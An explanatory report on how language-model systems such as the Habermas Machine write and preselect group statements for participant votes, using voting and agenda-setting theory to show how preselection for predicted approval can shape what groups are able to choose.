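# Who decides when people vote on statements written by an AI model

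## How statements written by a model reach a participant vote

Citizens' assemblies and public consultations often have to produce a short text that the group will endorse. Writing one is slow for a human facilitator, and close to impossible when the group has a thousand people. Since 2022, researchers have tried using large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of writing to generate text. Participants type in their opinions, a model turns them into candidate group statements, and the participants vote on the candidates.

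One model writes the statements, and a second model selects the few it predicts the participants will like. Participants can vote however they choose, but only on those few, which raises the question of how much their votes can decide. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) lists how people "vote with incomplete access to the space of options" among the topics that research on such tools has not explored.

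Suppose a group is discussing whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and a model writes candidate statements for them to vote on. One invented candidate reads: "Our city needs clean air and affordable transport, and any change should treat drivers fairly." This is a platitude, a statement that people endorse because it commits them to little. Another invented candidate reads: "The city should charge private cars £8 to enter the centre on weekdays and spend the money on buses." This is a specific statement, one that commits its supporters to something a reasonable person could reject. A group might sensibly prefer either, but the vote can show which only if both are on the ballot. If the ballot holds four versions of the platitude, the vote shows only which wording people like best.

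### One round of the Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who held that people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults living in the UK. Most came from an online crowdsourcing platform. A further sample of 200, representative of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status, took part in a virtual citizens' assembly over three weekly sessions. Participants worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes.

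A round starts with five minutes of private writing, in which each participant gives an opinion in 10 to 200 words. The average was 65 words. These opinions go into the prompt of the generator, the language model that writes the statements. The generator is a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which the team had trained further on group statements that earlier participants had rated as high in quality. It writes 16 statements, which this report calls drafts whether or not participants see them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system had no special mechanism for producing a diverse or representative set of drafts, only a check that the same draft did not appear twice.

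A second, much smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters, called the personalised reward model, then scores each draft for each participant. It takes the question, the participant's paragraph and the draft, and outputs a single number that predicts how much the participant would approve of the draft. The team trained it on rankings from earlier sessions. They split each ranking into pairs in which a participant preferred statement A to statement B, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers A to B depends on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are a and b, the chance is e^a / (e^a + e^b), so equal scores give a 50 per cent chance and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 per cent. The team also trained the model on quality ratings, so the score does not measure agreement alone.

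"Personalised" slightly overstates it, because everyone shares one reward model and only the participant's own paragraph makes its estimate personal. The model therefore predicts how someone would rank 16 texts from about 65 words by that person and patterns learned from earlier participants. Tessler and colleagues found that this small trained model was still their best predictor, doing better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger general-purpose model of the time.

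The system uses the scores to predict how each group member would rank the 16 drafts. It treats these predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election and keeps only the winning draft. This automatic step, called preselection, uses predicted approval to decide what participants will see.

The system repeats the whole procedure with fresh drafts until it has several winners, normally four. The participants then rate each of these statements for agreement and quality on seven-point scales, and rank them. The ranking is the final vote, and it alone decides which statement wins, so a group whose members marked all four "strongly disagree" would still end up with a winner.

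A second round follows. Each participant privately criticises the winning statement, the generator writes revised drafts in response, preselection narrows them down, and the participants rank those that remain. Finally, participants choose between the first winner and the revised one. In the main experiments, they preferred the revised one about two-thirds of the time.

### How the Schulze method counts the ballots

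Both the simulated election and the real one use the Schulze method, a rule for ranked ballots. For every pair of options, it counts how many voters rank each one above the other. If one option beats every other, it wins, and most small elections are decided this way.

The method earns its keep when the majorities run in a circle. Take seven voters and three statements on city traffic, one for a toll, one for a ban on old diesel cars and one for more buses:

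- Three voters rank toll, then ban, then buses.
- Two voters rank ban, then buses, then toll.
- Two voters rank buses, then toll, then ban.

Toll beats ban by 5 to 2 and ban beats buses by 5 to 2, but buses beats toll by 4 to 3, so every option loses to another. The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, giving each chain the strength of its weakest link. The chain from toll through ban to buses has five voters behind each link, so its strength is 5. Buses beats toll directly with a strength of only 4, so toll ranks above buses. Toll also ranks above ban, because its direct victory has a strength of 5 and the chain from ban through buses to toll has a strength of only 4, so toll wins.

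The team chose the Schulze method largely for its independence of clones, meaning that near-identical options do not split the vote between them. This matters because one model writes all 16 candidates and many come out alike. Under first-past-the-post voting, a dozen versions of the same mild compromise could divide their support and let an outlier win. The Schulze method prevents this, but Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the protection strictly applies only when every voter treats the copies as interchangeable. Drafts that are merely similar, they note, can still shift the outcome in ways that are hard to foresee.

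They also object that the rule is majoritarian. If three members of a group of five rank the same draft first, it beats every rival by at least 3 to 2 and wins, however much the other two dislike it. In the simulated election, this majority consists of predicted rankings.

### Sixty drafts out of sixty-four

Most of the model's drafts are discarded before participants vote. Tessler and colleagues generate 16 drafts in each run and describe the menu as the product of repeated runs. Chooi and colleagues put the number of runs at four, as does *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the article's supplementary materials. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which uses the data from the citizens' assembly, also has four initial and four revised statements for each question. Four runs of 16 make 64 drafts for a menu of four, so 60 are discarded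 before participants read any. If the revised menu is produced the same way, a full round on one question generates 128 drafts, of which participants read eight.

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) instead describes the menu as the top four from a single simulated election, which would mean 16 drafts and 12 discarded. The team's own description of repeated runs fits 64 drafts better, and the difference affects which drafts reach participants. With four separate runs, the menu contains the winner of each run, and these are not necessarily the four drafts the reward model would rank highest among all 64. A draft that came second in a strong run is excluded, although it might have beaten the winner of a weak one.

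Narrowing 64 candidates to one takes six halvings. Preselection does four of them, cutting the field to four statements, and the participants do the other two. This measure is crude because it counts drafts without considering their content. If all 64 say much the same thing, the group loses very little when 60 are discarded, and its choice is limited mainly by what the generator writes. The group could lose a lot if a handful of the 64 take a clear position and the reward model gives them low scores.

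The figure also does not hold for every experiment. When the team compared the machine with human mediators, each group saw only two statements, one from each. Some other sessions mixed versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. In one such session, on compulsory voting, two of the four statements shown to participants had never been through a simulated election. The full system's statement won the first vote. It proposed that the government raise turnout by non-coercive means, an idea that, according to the *Habermas Machine* explainer, no participant had brought up. The generator can therefore add new content as well as blend what it receives, though one session cannot show how often it does so.

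Cutting down the number of drafts is practical because reading all 64 would take about half an hour, and a round lasts 15 minutes. The machine's statements averaged 126 words in the comparison with human mediators, so 64 of them would come to about 8,000 words. Preselection also raises approval, as its designers intended. Tessler and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that when they removed components one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. That is a success if approval is the goal, but because this step affects approval so much, the content of the drafts it discards also matters.

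### Before and after the Habermas Machine

The basic design is older than the 2024 article. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, worked with 3,211 UK participants in 746 groups. Their generator, also a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, wrote 16 drafts, and a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft. The system averaged the predicted agreement across the group and kept the draft with the highest mean, without simulating an election. Participants then rated this draft and statements from other batches or other versions of the system on a seven-point scale, but did not vote to select one.

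Bakker and colleagues included a setting for how much weight to give the least satisfied members when combining the scores. At one end, the system takes the plain average, and at the other, it uses only the score of the most dissenting member. In a separate experiment, they found no reliable difference between these settings in either the average or the lowest agreement that participants reported. Having a ranking step mattered more than which formula it used, since the full system clearly outperformed a version with the same fine-tuning but no ranking.

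They picked their published example at random from those on divisive questions. In it, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits, and one of them argued firmly for it. The system wrote that the current limits are appropriate, which that participant could well reject. It also recommended stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of speeding, and few people would object to the education. Real statements often mix a commitment with a platitude like this, and a vote on the whole text doesn't show which part a participant supports or rejects.

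Ranked ballots later replaced averages because they avoid two problems. Averaging assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and it rewards anyone who exaggerates.

In a 2026 paper, the Habermas Machine team keeps the structure of generator, reward model and simulated election. The team gives 32 as an example number of drafts, allows for showing participants either the single winner or several of the top drafts, and suggests that prompted chatbots could replace the specially trained models. For a town of 1,000 residents, it proposes 100 virtual tables of ten, whose statements the machine would merge in clusters of ten and then merge again. Nobody has tested this scheme, in which preselection would happen at three levels. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".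 They did not see this in the small groups of 2024, where outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators, who were fellow participants and not professionals.

Remesh, a consultation platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, has a related design, but it uses predicted approval before the statements are written. In the version that Revel and Pénigaud describe, participants write short posts and vote on a fraction of each other's. A model predicts the missing votes, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 per cent, and the platform selects posts with high approval across demographic groups. A language model condenses those posts into statements, human experts review them and decide which ones to put to participants, and participants then vote on and rank those statements.

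Chooi and colleagues also sample many drafts from a model and select among them, but they replace the Schulze method with a rule that gives each minority a right to block in proportion to its size. Their voters so far are personas whose preferences ChatGPT supplied.

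## How control of the options steers a vote

In all of these systems, participants vote on statements they did not pick. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, use the term agenda-setting power for the influence that comes from picking the options or the order of voting on them. They developed the theory with school budgets and legislatures in mind. Some of their results require a proposer who can call one vote after another, so they have little bearing on a single ballot on four statements. Others require only a proposer who chooses what goes on the ballot.

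### A proposal that voters can only take or leave

Suppose a town is voting on the size of a budget, and each voter likes a budget less the further it is from their ideal figure. When voters are ordered by their ideal figures, the one in the middle is the median voter, whose ideal beats every other figure in a head-to-head majority vote. An option that beats every rival this way is called a Condorcet winner, and economists long took the median voter's ideal as the natural outcome of majority rule.

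Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that somebody has to propose an option before people can vote on it. In their model, a single agenda setter makes one proposal, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the law prescribes a fallback, called the reversion option, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, though not necessarily for selfish reasons. Romer and Rosenthal have in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe the community needs more of what the schools provide.

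Suppose the current budget is 2, the median voter's ideal is 5 and the setter's ideal is 10. A proposal of 10 fails because it is 5 away from the median voter's ideal, while the current budget is only 3 away. A proposal of 8 is also 3 away, so the median voter is indifferent, and the model counts indifferent voters as voting yes. The setter therefore proposes 8, and it passes. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, describes a point like 8 as the reflection of the status quo through the median voter's ideal. He shows that when preferences depend only on distance and the number of voters is odd, a majority prefers one option to another exactly when the median voter does.

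Other starting points give different results:

| Current budget | Setter's proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | none | 5 |
| 6 | none | 6 |

When the current budget already equals the median voter's ideal, the setter gains nothing, because a majority would vote down any increase. In the last row, most voters would like to cut the budget from 6 to 5, but only the setter can propose that. The setter prefers 6 to 5 and can keep the budget at 6 by proposing nothing.

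The worse the status quo is for voters, the more the setter can extract. In the 1970s, American budget reformers wanted to make agencies justify their spending from zero every few years. But Romer and Rosenthal concluded that if a budget of zero would be a disaster, an agency that controls the proposal can use that threat to get more than it would have got with last year's budget as the fallback. For the same reason, voters may do better when a setter can levy some tax without their approval than when all taxation requires a vote.

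They also describe a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge in a community of three voters. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, all three would prefer a cheaper new bridge to the one a majority approves, but nobody offers it to them. Winning a vote against a poor alternative is therefore weak evidence that people wanted that proposal. The condition of the old bridge also affects which voter's support decides the vote, and that voter is not always the one in the middle. The arithmetic in the table therefore depends on voters disliking too much and too little equally.

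The model is deliberately simple, with one vote, full turnout, and a setter who knows what every voter wants. Romer and Rosenthal suggested checking it against school budgets in Oregon, where a district could spend up to a limit without asking its voters. The limit grew by 6 per cent a year from a base fixed in 1916, so neighbouring districts had very different fallback budgets for reasons unrelated to their current needs. If the model is right, districts with a small base should spend more, other things being equal.

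Voters in this model can reject the setter's proposal and keep the current budget of 2. Suppose the setter removes that option and asks the town to choose between 9 and 10. The median voter's ideal is still 5, so 9 wins, although it is 4 away from that ideal and the current budget is only 3 away. A majority would have preferred to keep the current budget. Adding options does not help if they are all similar. For example, 9.7 wins on a ballot of 9.7, 9.8, 9.9 and 10, but the current budget would beat anything above 8 if it were also on the ballot.

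The ranking step of the Habermas Machine has no reversion option, because one of the statements wins however little people like it. Adding "none of these" to the ballot would provide one, but how much it protected the group would depend on how they felt about ending up with no statement. People who have spent an evening on a question may accept a weak text to avoid leaving with nothing, as the voters with a very bad bridge approve an expensive new one.

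### Majorities that can lead almost anywhere

When the options lie along a single line, the median voter limits what a proposer can get. Most political questions have several parts, and then there is usually no such voter. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) considered a proposer who can call a series of votes, each between the current winner and one new option. If the options vary in at least two dimensions and none of them beats all the others, a suitable series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. The theorem assumes that people always vote for whichever of the two options they prefer, and the proposer has to know those preferences.

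In an invented example, a council of three must decide how many millions to spend on buses and how many on cycle lanes. Ana wants 40 for buses and 40 for cycle lanes, Ben wants 80 and 40, and Cara wants 60 and 80. Each councillor prefers whichever budget is closer to their own on a graph with buses along one axis and cycle lanes along the other. The current budget is 60 and 50, roughly in the middle of the three. An official who wants to spend more makes three proposals in turn.

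| Buses, cycle lanes | Distance from Ana | Distance from Ben | Distance from Cara | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 50 (current) | 22.4 | 22.4 | 30.0 | |
| 60, 31 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 49.0 | Ana, Ben |
| 22, 50 | 20.6 | 58.9 | 48.4 | Ana, Cara |
| 106, 91 | 83.4 | 57.2 | 47.3 | Ben, Cara |

Each proposal passes by 2 to 1. Total spending rises from 110 to 197, and all three councillors end up further from what they want than when they started. All three would vote to go back to the first budget, so the official has to make sure nobody proposes it.

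Each proposal makes two councillors slightly better off and the third much worse off. The official can find such a proposal by drawing a straight line through the ideal budgets of two councillors and reflecting the current budget across it. The reflected budget is exactly as far from each of the two ideals as the current one, so a point just short of it is slightly closer to both. Miller proves that unless some option beats all the others, every option loses to at least one that lies further from the centre. The official can repeat this step until the winning budget is much further from the centre than the one the official wants. The councillors will then vote to move back towards the centre, so the official can propose the intended budget last.

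The exceptions are rare. With an odd number of voters and preferences based on distance, an option is generally unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal and the other voters' ideals pair off in exactly opposite directions from it. For the council, one member's ideal would have to lie on the straight line between the other two. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the theorem beyond preferences based on distance and showed that majority votes can generally still connect almost any two points.

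Miller doubts that a real proposer could do this easily. He uses a measure called the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters on either side. For the three councillors, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by their ideals, and its radius is about 12. One vote can move the outcome away from the centre of the yolk by at most twice the radius, or about 25. The three proposals above moved it by 19, 17 and 22. In a group with a small yolk, the proposer would need many votes to move the outcome far, and the proposals would have to swing from one side of the debate to the other, which might well make people suspicious.

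### The flying club

Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, came to the subject partly because they belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its fleet of aircraft. Earlier meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

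*On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975), the working paper behind the article, combines an application to a real decision with a mathematical model and several series of experiments. Levine and Plott varied the agenda, meaning how a committee groups its options as it adopts or eliminates them. They concluded that the grouping has a major effect on what a committee chooses, and that the effect is regular enough to model.

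A smaller club, also invented, shows how grouping the options can change the result. Its nine members are choosing one aeroplane. Four want a four-seater, three want a two-seater and two want a six-seater. The other five members all rank the four-seater second, so it would beat the two-seater by 6 to 3 and the six-seater by 7 to 2, which makes it the Condorcet winner. If the chair first asks whether to buy a two-seater or something larger, "something larger" wins and the four-seater then beats the six-seater. If the chair instead first asks whether to buy the all-round four-seater or one of the more specialised planes, and members vote for whichever group contains their favourite, the specialised planes win by 5 to 4 and the four-seater is out. The two-seater then wins the second vote, assuming the four-seater's supporters prefer the two-seater to the six-seater.

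Plott and Levine claimed that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but said they did not know how far those circumstances extend. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), a follow-up study, described their evidence for agenda influence as leaving "little doubt", but noted that their experiments had severely restricted conversation among committee members. People who can talk may notice what the chair is doing and agree on a response. Participants in the Habermas Machine have less opportunity to do this because they write their opinions and criticisms privately.

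Preselection also eliminates options within groups if each run of drafts has its own simulated election. Nobody designs those groups to favour a particular draft, so being placed in a strong group is more like an unlucky tournament draw than manipulation by the chair.

### Voters who look ahead

The second chair's plan fails if members think one vote ahead. The two members who want a six-seater can see that voting for the specialised planes will give them the two-seater, which they like least. They do better by supporting the four-seater in the first vote, which it then survives by 6 to 3. McKelvey's official also depends on voters not thinking ahead. Ana would not have voted for a budget of 22 and 50 if she had known where it would lead.

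Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found in 1984 that if voters look ahead, a proposer who has to announce the full list of proposals in advance can lead them only to options that the status quo does not cover. One option covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every option that beats it also beats the other. The council's original budget of 60 and 50 covers its final budget of 106 and 91. All three councillors prefer the original, so any budget that a majority prefers to the original is also one that a majority prefers to the final budget. No fixed list can therefore lead look-ahead voters from the original budget to the final one.

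Options that nothing covers form the uncovered set, which tends to lie near the middle of opinion. According to Miller, it always fits within a circle that has the same centre as the yolk and four times its radius. *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* shows that the uncovered set contains the results of two-candidate elections, bargaining in small committees, and strategic voting in a legislature that sets its own agenda. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) shows that the possible results can be an even smaller set under the usual amendment procedure, in which each winner faces the next proposal.

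These results are reassuring only where agendas work that way. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that legislatures, including the United States Congress, often use other kinds of agenda. When the analysis includes every kind that common parliamentary practice permits, the agenda again has more influence over the result, even when people vote strategically.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, question a different assumption, that the proposer has to fix the list beforehand. A committee chair can often wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next. This makes the chair more flexible, but it also means the chair can't make binding promises about later proposals. Voters know that in the last round, out of the options that can pass, the chair will propose the one that suits the chair best.

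Their example has four policies, w, x, y and z, which the agenda setter prefers in that order. The current policy is z, the setter's least favourite. Three voters rank the policies as follows:

- Voter 1 ranks them z, w, x, y.
- Voter 2 ranks them x, y, z, w.
- Voter 3 ranks them y, z, w, x.

One majority prefers y to z, another prefers x to y, and a third prefers w to x. If voters were short-sighted, the setter could reach w by proposing y, then x, then w. But if voters look ahead and the list is fixed, the best the setter can get is x, because z covers w.

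With three rounds and no fixed list, the setter gets w after all, which you can see by working backwards. In the last round, the setter will propose the best policy that can pass, which turns z into y, y into x, or x into w. In the second round, if z is still in place, the setter proposes y. Accepting it leads to x in the last round and rejecting it leads to y, so the voters accept, since a majority prefers x to y. If y is already in place at the start of the second round, the same reasoning leads to w. The first vote, on whether to replace z with y, is therefore a choice between finishing at w and finishing at x. A majority prefers w, so the voters accept y and the later rounds lead to w.

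All three voters prefer z, the policy they began with, to w, the policy they ended with, even though they fully understood the procedure. They could not have kept z, because voting down the first proposal would only have led to another one.

Ali and colleagues prove that a setter with enough rounds always gets their favourite policy, whatever the starting point, if and only if every other policy has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. They call such a situation manipulable. If the number of policies is finite, the setter needs at most one round fewer than that number. When policies lie on a single line and there is a median voter, the condition fails unless the setter and the median voter want the same thing. In the standard spatial model, it almost always holds once policies vary in at least three dimensions. A setter can also make a situation manipulable by adding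 money to the bargain, and three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule.

The setter's power also depends on a deadline. If talks can continue indefinitely, voters can always reopen the question, which severely limits the setter's power in earlier models cited by Ali and colleagues. In their own model, the setter prefers a moderate number of rounds to a single vote or an endless negotiation, and would benefit from inventing a reason to stop.

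### Putting everything on one ballot

A single ranked ballot removes much of this control. Participants in the Habermas Machine rank all the options at once, so nobody gains by controlling the order of votes. If the official put all four budgets on one ballot and the councillors ranked them honestly, the last budget could not win. It loses to the original by 3 to 0, while each victory in the chain leading from it back to the original has only two votes behind it. The other three budgets would tie. McKelvey's official succeeds because each budget is dropped once it loses, whereas a ranked ballot keeps them all under consideration.

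Systems with several rounds reintroduce some sequential voting. The Habermas Machine's last vote is between the first winner and the revised statement. The first winner acts as a reversion option, so a majority can reject the revision, but only in favour of another statement from the machine. The statements that lost the first vote do not return. The machine's designers built it to find statements that people will like, whereas the agenda setters in these models have a favourite outcome of their own. The theory shows what a proposer can do, but it is not evidence that anyone is using the position that way.

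What a ranked ballot cannot correct is the choice of what goes on it. The classic demonstration needs only three voters and three options. One voter ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so each option loses to one of the others. With all three on the ballot, the Schulze method produces a tie, since every victory is by 2 to 1. If someone leaves one option off, there is a clear winner:

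| Option left off | Result between the other two | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C by 2 to 1 | B |
| B | C beats A by 2 to 1 | C |
| C | A beats B by 2 to 1 | A |

Whoever removes one of the three options can make any of them win by dropping the one that would have beaten it. The voters rank the remaining options honestly, the count is correct, and a majority supports each result. Voting strategically would not help them, because when only two options remain, the best they can do is vote for the one they prefer.

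To exploit a cycle like this, the person drawing up the ballot has to know how people will rank the options. A human chair would have to guess, while a system with preselection predicts each participant's ranking from a short paragraph, though its predictions can be wrong. These predictions help the system find a popular statement, but they are also the kind of information that the setter is assumed to have in agenda-setting models.

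### Leaving out the favourite

Leaving out an option can change the result even when there is no cycle in people's preferences and whoever chooses the options doesn't know how people would vote. Suppose five participants have been discussing whether the city should charge drivers, and four of them would rank a specific statement proposing an £8 charge first. If that statement was drafted but did not reach the menu, it cannot win. The participants instead rank four versions of "clean air and fair treatment for drivers", and the Schulze method correctly finds the version that most of them prefer.

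No other voting rule would have saved the charge, because the ballots contain no information about it. Someone who ranks the four versions 1, 2, 3, 4 might place the missing statement above all of them or below all of them, and the ballot would look the same either way. A better voting rule can only correct problems among the options offered, such as vote-splitting.

The organisers learn a little more from agreement ratings. If everyone rated all four statements poorly, that would suggest the options were bad. High ratings are harder to interpret because people can support what they are offered while wanting something else, like the voters who approve an expensive bridge. Someone may sincerely agree that the city needs clean air and still prefer a statement that also covers how to pay for it.

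This kind of control requires much less than McKelvey's. It works with a single vote, whether the options lie on a line or in many dimensions, and however far-sighted the voters are. A facilitator can also exercise it by accident, because dropping the charge for looking too controversial for the group has the same effect on the vote as dropping it out of opposition to the policy.

How much a group loses when an option is left out depends on which options remain. If the median voter on the budget line is at 5, leaving out 5 matters little when the menu includes 4.9, but a great deal when every remaining option is above 9. The number of options is therefore a poor guide to how much the voters can decide. Two statements that take opposite positions on the charge give them more choice than four that avoid the subject.

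Removing an option that would have lost can also change the winner. The seven voters in the earlier example chose a toll over more buses and a ban on old diesel cars. If someone removes the ban, buses beat the toll by 4 to 3. A majority preferred buses to the toll all along, and the toll had won only because it beat the ban and the ban beat buses.

The same example also shows how adding an option can change the result. On a ballot with only the toll and buses, buses win. A supporter of the toll could add the ban, which has no chance of winning, and make the toll win without changing anyone's opinion. *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) studies elections in which candidates decide whether to stand. It shows that a candidate who would lose can sometimes change the winner by entering or withdrawing. This is true of every voting procedure that elects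 a candidate whom all voters rank first, if there is one, except procedures that simply follow the wishes of one voter.

In these systems, preselection determines which drafts people vote on, whereas candidates in an election can choose whether to stand. The Schulze method is independent of clones, but adding or removing a losing statement that differs from the rest, like the diesel ban, can still change which statement wins.

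## How selection for predicted approval can remove specific statements

In the Habermas Machine, a draft proposing an £8 charge has to win a simulated election before participants see it. Specific statements like this may do badly because every commitment gives somebody a reason to object.

### What each commitment costs

The statement about the city charge contains at least four commitments: the city should charge drivers, the price should be £8, the charge should apply on weekdays, and the money should go to buses. A participant might agree with charging drivers but think £8 is too much, or accept the price but want the money spent on cycle lanes. People would find very little to object to in the platitude about clean air and fair treatment.

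Suppose each participant accepts any one commitment with probability 0.8, independently of the other commitments, and approves of a statement only if they accept everything in it. The chance that they approve of a statement with n commitments is then 0.8^n. The last two columns apply this to five people who decide independently.

| Commitments | One participant approves | At least three of five approve | All five approve |
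|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Four in five people support each commitment on its own, but most people reject a statement that contains all four. The chance of unanimous support falls fastest, from about a third with one commitment to about a tenth with two. A statement with no commitments gets everyone's approval.

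Real opinions are not independent, and the result depends heavily on how they overlap. Approval stays at 80 per cent if the same 80 per cent of people accept all four commitments, but falls to 20 per cent if each commitment puts off a different fifth of the population. A commitment can also win people over, as when someone who dislikes the charge accepts it because the money goes to buses. On a seven-point scale, someone who dislikes one detail may move from "agree" to "somewhat agree" rather than reject the whole text. The model shows why adding commitments tends to lower approval, but the size of the drop will vary from question to question.

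Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Approval is a reasonable sign that a group has found common ground, but a system that selects the draft with the highest predicted approval from many may choose one that people approve of because it commits them to little.

### From 16 drafts to a menu of four

Preselection can turn a small disadvantage into a large one, because a draft has to beat 15 others to reach the menu. As a worst case, suppose a platitude wins the simulated election whenever the batch contains one. A specific draft then wins only if all 16 drafts are specific. If each draft has probability s of being specific, this happens with probability s^16. The menu holds the winners of four batches, so the chance that it contains at least one specific statement is 1 − (1 − s^16)^4.

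If 90 per cent of drafts are specific, a batch has a 19 per cent chance of containing no platitudes, and the chance that at least one of the four batches contains none is 56 per cent. The table compares this with picking four drafts at random. It also includes the other account of the Habermas Machine, by Revel and Pénigaud, in which the menu is the top four drafts from a single batch.

| Specific drafts | Menu picked at random | Winners of four batches | Top four of one batch |
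|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 56% | 93% |
| 70% | 99% | 1.3% | 25% |
| 50% | 94% | under 0.01% | 1.1% |

*Chance that the menu contains at least one specific statement. The last two columns assume that every platitude beats every specific draft.*

A generator that writes mostly specific statements can still produce a menu with none. If 90 per cent of its statements are specific, a batch contains 1.6 platitudes on average, and a single platitude is enough to be selected over the specific statements. Taking the top four statements from one batch works better because a single platitude can fill only one of the four places.

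Larger batches make a specific statement less likely to reach the menu. If 90 per cent of drafts are specific and there are four batches, the chance that the menu includes a specific statement is 99 per cent with four drafts per batch, but only 13 per cent with 32, the example number in the Habermas Machine team's 2026 paper. The extra drafts give platitudes more chances to appear, although searching more drafts normally helps to find a better one.

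These figures rest on strong assumptions. The calculation treats each draft as either specific or a platitude, although real drafts often mix a commitment with a platitude. It also treats drafts as independent, although they all come from one model given the same opinions. If the generator produced only specific drafts on some questions and only platitudes on others, preselection would not change the mix, and the menu would contain a specific statement on 90, 70 or 50 per cent of questions, matching the generator's overall share of specific drafts.

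The near-zero figures depend most on the assumption that platitudes always win. If a specific draft instead won a quarter of the batches that contain both kinds, 68 per cent of menus would include at least one specific draft, even if only half of all drafts were specific. The figures are therefore close to zero only when the preference for platitudes is very consistent. An organiser could also try to raise the share of specific drafts by asking for detail in the prompt.

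### If people also value substance

People may want a statement that settles something. Suppose participants rank a draft above a platitude if they accept every commitment in it, and below the platitude if they reject any. In a group of five, the specific draft then beats the platitude whenever at least three members accept all of it. That happens 94 per cent of the time with one commitment, 75 per cent with two, 52 per cent with three and 33 per cent with four (see the first table). If the reward model predicts those rankings correctly, preselection will usually favour a draft with one or two commitments over a platitude, but a draft with many commitments will still be at a disadvantage.

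The choice of statement also depends on how opinions are combined. Suppose all five members would rate their agreement with the platitude at 6 out of 7, while four would rate the £8 charge at 7 and the fifth would rate it at 1. The platitude has the higher average, 6.0 to 5.8, but the charge wins 4 to 1 on ranked ballots. The 2022 system averaged predicted agreement and the Habermas Machine simulates rankings, so the same opinions could put a platitude on the first system's menu and a specific statement on the second's.

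It is unclear which of the two statements participants would rank higher. Tessler and colleagues asked people to rank statements by how far they agreed with them. Someone can agree completely with both the need for clean air in the city and the £8 charge, and would then have no instruction on which to put first. The reward model's predictions therefore depend partly on how earlier participants ranked statements they agreed with equally.

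### Statements with and without preselection

In their 2022 experiments, Bakker and colleagues made a fairly direct comparison between their full system, which selected one of 16 drafts, and a version in which the same fine-tuned generator wrote a single draft, shown to participants without selection. The same groups rated statements from both versions without knowing which was which.

Some questions were divisive, meaning that at least one group member had initially taken the opposite side from the others. On 40.8 per cent of these (95 per cent confidence interval 35.4 to 46.2), the full system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. Without preselection, the figure was 31.9 per cent (26.8 to 36.9). The two intervals overlap slightly. An analysis of all the agreement ratings also found a small preference for the full system's statements, which was unlikely to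 be due to chance.

Two versions of the same base model that were prompted but not fine-tuned achieved unanimous support on 31.6 and 33.8 per cent of divisive questions. Fine-tuning alone therefore did not help on this measure, and results improved only when the system could choose among drafts. Bakker and colleagues had fine-tuned the generator on statements rated highly for quality rather than agreement, so that it would keep producing a range of positions from which preselection could pick the popular ones.

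Preselection thus seems to raise approval, but unanimous support doesn't show that a statement commits to anything specific. Almost any group would probably support "We all want safe roads" unanimously. The system may have raised approval by finding positions everyone could accept, by picking vaguer drafts, or both. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly why people preferred the system's statements. People also gave the full system's statements more "excellent" ratings for quality, so the statements may have been more sensible or better written.

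Another test counts against the idea that the statements were generic. The team sometimes left one or two members' opinions out of the prompt without telling them. On the seven-point scale, those members agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less than members whose opinions were included, but they did not rate its quality reliably lower. A pure platitude should appeal equally to both, so the statements must have contained something that depended on the group's opinions. The test doesn't show whether preselection made the statements more or less specific.

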